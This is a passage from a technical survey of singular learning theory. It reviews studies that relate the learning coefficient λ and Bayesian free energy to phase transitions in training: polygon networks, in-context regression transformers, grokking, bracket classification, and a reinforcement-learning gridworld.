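where c is the target slope. Starting from p = 0.001, the product reaches half its target at about t = 1.9 if c = 2 and at about t = 3.5 if c = 1. Levine describes how Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli extended this calculation to networks with many units and no nonlinearity. Under suitable starting conditions, such a network learns the components of its target one after another, the largest first. The loss stays on a plateau near a saddle until the next component takes off.

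Each new component makes the learned function more complex, so complexity rises as the loss falls. Finding a rising λ and a falling loss in an experiment therefore does not distinguish this explanation from the Bayesian one. Here the sample size n affects the timing only through how accurately the data determine c, whereas in the Bayesian calculation, which phase has the lower free energy depends on n. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents both explanations as reasons for sudden transitions.

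Chen and colleagues see the two accounts as compatible. They argue that work on linear networks generally used ad hoc, data-dependent definitions of complexity, and that internal model selection may supply the missing theory. This is not yet established, because the usual definition of λ fails at the saddles where the plateaus lie. Levine poses the open problem of finding the right quantity at a saddle and proving or refuting that it rises as the loss falls.

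### Gradient descent on the polygon network

Chen and colleagues also trained their polygon network by SGD on 1,000 examples. In one set of runs, they started close to a 4-gon and trained for 4,500 passes through the data in batches of 20. In the second set, they started 400 runs from parameters drawn from the posterior at n = 100 and trained for 5,000 passes.

In both sets, the loss stayed on long plateaus separated by sudden drops. The plateaus were at the losses of the polygons and their variants, the critical points around which the posterior also gathers. The estimated λ rose at each drop. Some estimates were negative at the most degenerate points, so the order of the estimates is more informative than their size.

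The SGD runs passed through several kinds of 4-gon, and some went on to the 5-gon and then to the 5⁺-gon, which ignores one input but outputs its average value. Chen and colleagues never saw a run go from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, although this is the main transition in the posterior, which already favours the 6-gon at n = 1,000. The runs test the optimiser and show a correlation with λ. They are good evidence that SGD and Bayesian learning involve the same solutions, but much weaker evidence that both move between those solutions in the same way.

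### A Bayesian counterpart for each training transition

Chen and colleagues propose that whenever training moves a network from one phase to another, there should be a sample size at which the posterior shifts from the first phase to the second. They call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It does not require every shift in the posterior to have a matching transition in training, so the missing step from the 5-gon to the 6-gon does not contradict it.

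A training transition lowers the loss. If the constant terms are equal, the two phases can then swap rank in posterior probability only if λ rises, so the hypothesis predicts that λ usually rises. Chen and colleagues found a plausible counterpart for six of the eight kinds of transition they list in their runs. Their analysis of the other two was inconclusive.

The hypothesis is modest because it only requires the two phases to swap rank relative to each other. For example, the 5⁺-gon overtakes the 5-gon only when the 6-gon already dominates both, and at a larger n than the 1,000 training examples. A counterpart can therefore exist without indicating when a network will make the transition or where it will go next.

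Many posterior transitions may have no counterpart in training because a loss barrier separates the two phases. Posterior odds depend on the loss and volume of each phase, not on how high the loss is between them. For noisy gradient descent that samples the posterior, the typical time to cross a barrier of height h grows roughly as exp(nh). With h = 0.01, this factor is about 22,000 at n = 1,000 and about 10⁴³ at n = 10,000. Without noise, crossing may be impossible. In the abx network with c = 1, a run that starts with both weights positive and takes small steps always ends on the positive branch of the hyperbola, however much posterior probability the other branch has.

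*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) found that its Bayesian predictions agreed with networks trained by the Adam optimiser, but it had filtered out runs that got stuck at poor minima.

The obstacle for the 5-gon may be simpler. Its sixth arrow and bias can vary within a certain range without changing the loss, so no gradient pushes them towards forming a sixth corner.

### A general solution that gives way to a specialised one

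In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) looked for the same trade-off in networks with 2.65 million parameters. Each input sequence contains 16 pairs (x, y), where x has eight coordinates and y is the dot product of x with a hidden vector t, plus noise. The vector t, called the task, stays the same throughout a sequence, so the network can infer it from earlier pairs and use it to predict the next y. During training, the tasks come from a fixed list of M vectors.

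One natural way to do this is ridge regression, which treats t as an arbitrary Gaussian vector and also works for tasks not on the list. The other, the specialised solution, averages the M listed tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the sequence so far. It has the lower loss on the training distribution for every finite M, but its advantage shrinks as M grows.

Carroll and colleagues trained networks on M tasks, with M ranging from 1 to 32,768, and one network on an unlimited supply of tasks. They tracked each network's predictions during training and its loss on new tasks.

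| Number of tasks M | Course of training | Final solution |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6 | directly to the specialised solution | specialised |
| 6 and 8 | slightly towards ridge regression, then away | specialised |
| 16 to 128 | close to ridge regression, then away | specialised |
| 182 and 256 | close to ridge regression, then partly away | in between |
| 362 or more | directly to ridge regression | ridge regression |

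They explain this pattern with the formula for the posterior odds. For small M, the specialised solution should have both the lower loss and the lower λ, so it should dominate at every n. As M grows, the specialised solution has to store more tasks, so its λ should rise above that of ridge regression, and the posterior should then favour ridge regression until n is large enough. Estimates of λ broadly matched these predictions. The specialised solution's λ rose with M and passed that of ridge regression at about the M where networks began to approach ridge regression first. Above M = 32 it unexpectedly levelled off, perhaps because the networks only approximated the ideal solution.

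A weakness of the comparison is that Carroll and colleagues could estimate λ only for solutions that training had reached. They therefore took the value for ridge regression from networks trained with very many tasks and the values for the specialised solution from networks trained with few. Because they did not sample the posterior, the correlation they found is between λ and what the optimiser does.

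For any finite number of tasks M, the specialised solution has the lower loss, so the posterior must eventually favour it. This prediction failed for networks trained on 362 or more tasks, which never left ridge regression. The training may have been too short or the networks too small, but gradient descent may also really differ from Bayesian learning here. Carroll and colleagues leave the question open.

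### Does free energy predict how long a transition takes?

Some networks fit their training data early but improve abruptly on new data much later, a delay known as grokking. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether free energy predicts the length of the delay. The hypothesis, adapted from the Arrhenius law for chemical reactions, is that the logarithm of the delay is a linear function of the change in free energy between the network's early and late solutions.

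Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks to add two numbers modulo 53, each on a random 40 per cent of the possible pairs. For the 168 networks that grokked, Lakkapragada estimated λ before and after the transition and plotted the change in free energy against the waiting time. The trend was consistent with the hypothesis, but the fit was weak. In a second test, on 60 networks from the same family as the polygon network, the sign of the slope depended on the method used to detect transitions, and Lakkapragada called the result inconclusive.

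Both tests look only for a correlation, and they may use the wrong quantity. In chemistry, the speed of a reaction depends on the height of the barrier between the starting and final states. The free energy difference between those states determines only the ratio of the forward and backward speeds, so two transitions with the same difference can take very different times. Lakkapragada did not measure the barriers and names a method for doing so as future work. Leaving out the 332 networks that never grokked also removes the longest waiting times, which could weaken or distort the trend.

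### Grokking as a move to a lower λ

In grokking, the training loss is already close to zero when the network starts to generalise, so it does not fit the pattern of falling loss and rising complexity. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) propose that the network moves from a memorising solution with a high λ to a generalising solution with a lower one. They keep the dataset fixed and do not equate n with training time. In their view, λ determines which solution has the larger posterior weight, and the optimiser's dynamics determine when the network reaches it.

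Their network adds numbers modulo p with K hidden units, each of which squares its input. For such networks they derive λ exactly. A hidden unit has 2p input weights and p output weights, and rescaling makes one of these 3p numbers redundant. If the units are distinct and in general position, and K is not too large, this gives

λ = ½K(3p − 1)

for a solution that generalises. For the memorising solution, they treat the input weights as frozen at random values and obtain a λ between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK.

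These formulas do not establish the proposed order. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, as in the main experiment, the memorising solution has a λ of at most 27,136, and the generalising solution has a λ of 80,896. Cullen and colleagues note that λ is lower if the network effectively uses fewer distinct units. The generalising solution would have to use at most 343 of the 1,024 units to fall below the memorising solution's upper bound. The comparison is also uneven because freezing the input weights excludes any contribution they make to the memorising solution's λ.

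The measurements are more favourable. Over 100 random seeds, λ estimated from the training data alone rose to a peak and then fell, while training accuracy hardly changed and accuracy on new data rose sharply. But the total curvature of the loss followed almost the same course until the end of the transition, when it rose as λ continued to fall. During grokking, λ therefore provided little information beyond curvature. The experiment shows a correlation with λ but does not test the posterior or the cause of the move.

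### Choosing between two solutions by changing the data

An experimenter can go beyond correlation by changing λ and observing what the optimiser does. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, did this with transformers that classify strings of brackets as correct or incorrect. The training data contain no strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an incorrect order, so two rules fit the data perfectly. One checks that the brackets nest properly, and the other only counts them. Accuracy on the excluded strings shows which rule a network has learned, since the nesting rule rejects them and the counting rule accepts them.

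Both solutions have zero loss, so the posterior should favour the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet estimated how giving more weight to each training string would change λ at each solution. Two types of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for an extra pair of closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have one extra pair of opening or closing brackets, and for most of their length more brackets have closed than opened. Both rules reject both types, so adding them to the training data does not directly distinguish between the rules.

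Wang and Murfet added each type to a separate copy of the training data, estimated λ again for 15 of the original networks, and then trained 100 new networks on each version.

| Training data | λ of the nesting solution | λ of the counting solution | Mean accuracy of new networks on excluded strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | baseline | baseline | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | rises substantially | hardly changes | 0.004 |
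| More "almost equal" strings | falls strongly | falls slightly | 0.497 |

With more "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned to count, whereas more "almost equal" strings increased the number that learned nesting. Wang and Murfet had expected the "almost equal" strings to work by raising the counting solution's λ, but λ fell for both solutions. The difference between the two λ values still moved in favour of nesting.

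This is the most direct test of the optimiser among these studies, because the experimenters used λ to choose the intervention and then observed the outcome. They did not measure how the posterior divides between the two solutions, and they acknowledge that the link from the posterior to SGD is a hypothesis. The second result may have a simpler explanation. "Almost equal" strings have obvious nesting errors and nearly equal counts, so adding them may just give gradient descent an easier signal for nesting. Ruling this out would require strings for which λ and ease of learning predict opposite results.

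### From loss to regret

Elliott and colleagues extend the formula to reinforcement learning, where a network chooses actions and receives rewards instead of correct answers. The network with parameter w defines a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. The policy's regret G(w) is the highest average return any parameter achieves minus its own average return.

Elliott and colleagues estimate G(w) from n recorded episodes, which may come from other policies, such as earlier versions of the same network. They weight each episode's regret by the ratio of the episode's probability under w to its probability under the policy that produced it. The environment's probabilities cancel in this ratio, so the calculation requires only the probabilities of the actions. The average of these weighted regrets is G_n(w), and they define a generalised posterior proportional to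 the prior times exp(−nG_n(w)). Because regret is not a negative log likelihood, this posterior depends on the units of reward. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as raising n tenfold with the same average regret.

The theorem gives the free energy of a small region around a minimum w_0 as

F_n = nG_n(w_0) + λ log n + smaller terms

where λ is the exponent for the volume of parameters with nearly the same regret. The policies must depend analytically on the parameters, and the prior must be positive and analytic. A further condition is that no possible episode may earn more than the best average return from its starting state. This holds if actions have predictable results and the network can represent an optimal policy. It fails for a bet that pays 1 or 0 with equal probability and is the best available option. The best average return is then ½, and a winning episode has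 a regret of −½.

The average regret at an optimal policy is zero, so if no episode has negative regret, every episode must have exactly zero. The random fluctuations then vanish at the optimum, as they do for a realizable source in ordinary learning. A minimum with higher regret needs a separate condition, similar to relatively finite variance, that one has to check case by case.

Elliott and colleagues trained a network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in some episodes and could be anywhere in the others. Training typically passed through three phases. In the first, the mouse moved up or left at random; in the second, it headed for the corner and collected the cheese if it lay on a suitable path; in the third, it went straight to the cheese. Across 25 networks, the mean estimates of λ in these phases were 28, 126 and 329. These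 networks used the settings that most often produced two transitions, so they are not a sample of typical runs.

The theorem concerns the generalised posterior, while the experiment finds a correlation between λ and the stages of ordinary training. The first two phases are not optimal, so the theorem applies to them only if they are local minima and meet the separate condition. Training skipped the middle phase under some settings, and the posterior can skip it too. With these estimates of λ and equal constant terms, the middle phase would never have the lowest free energy if the step from the first phase to the middle one lowered the regret by less than about half as much as the step from the middle phase to the last.
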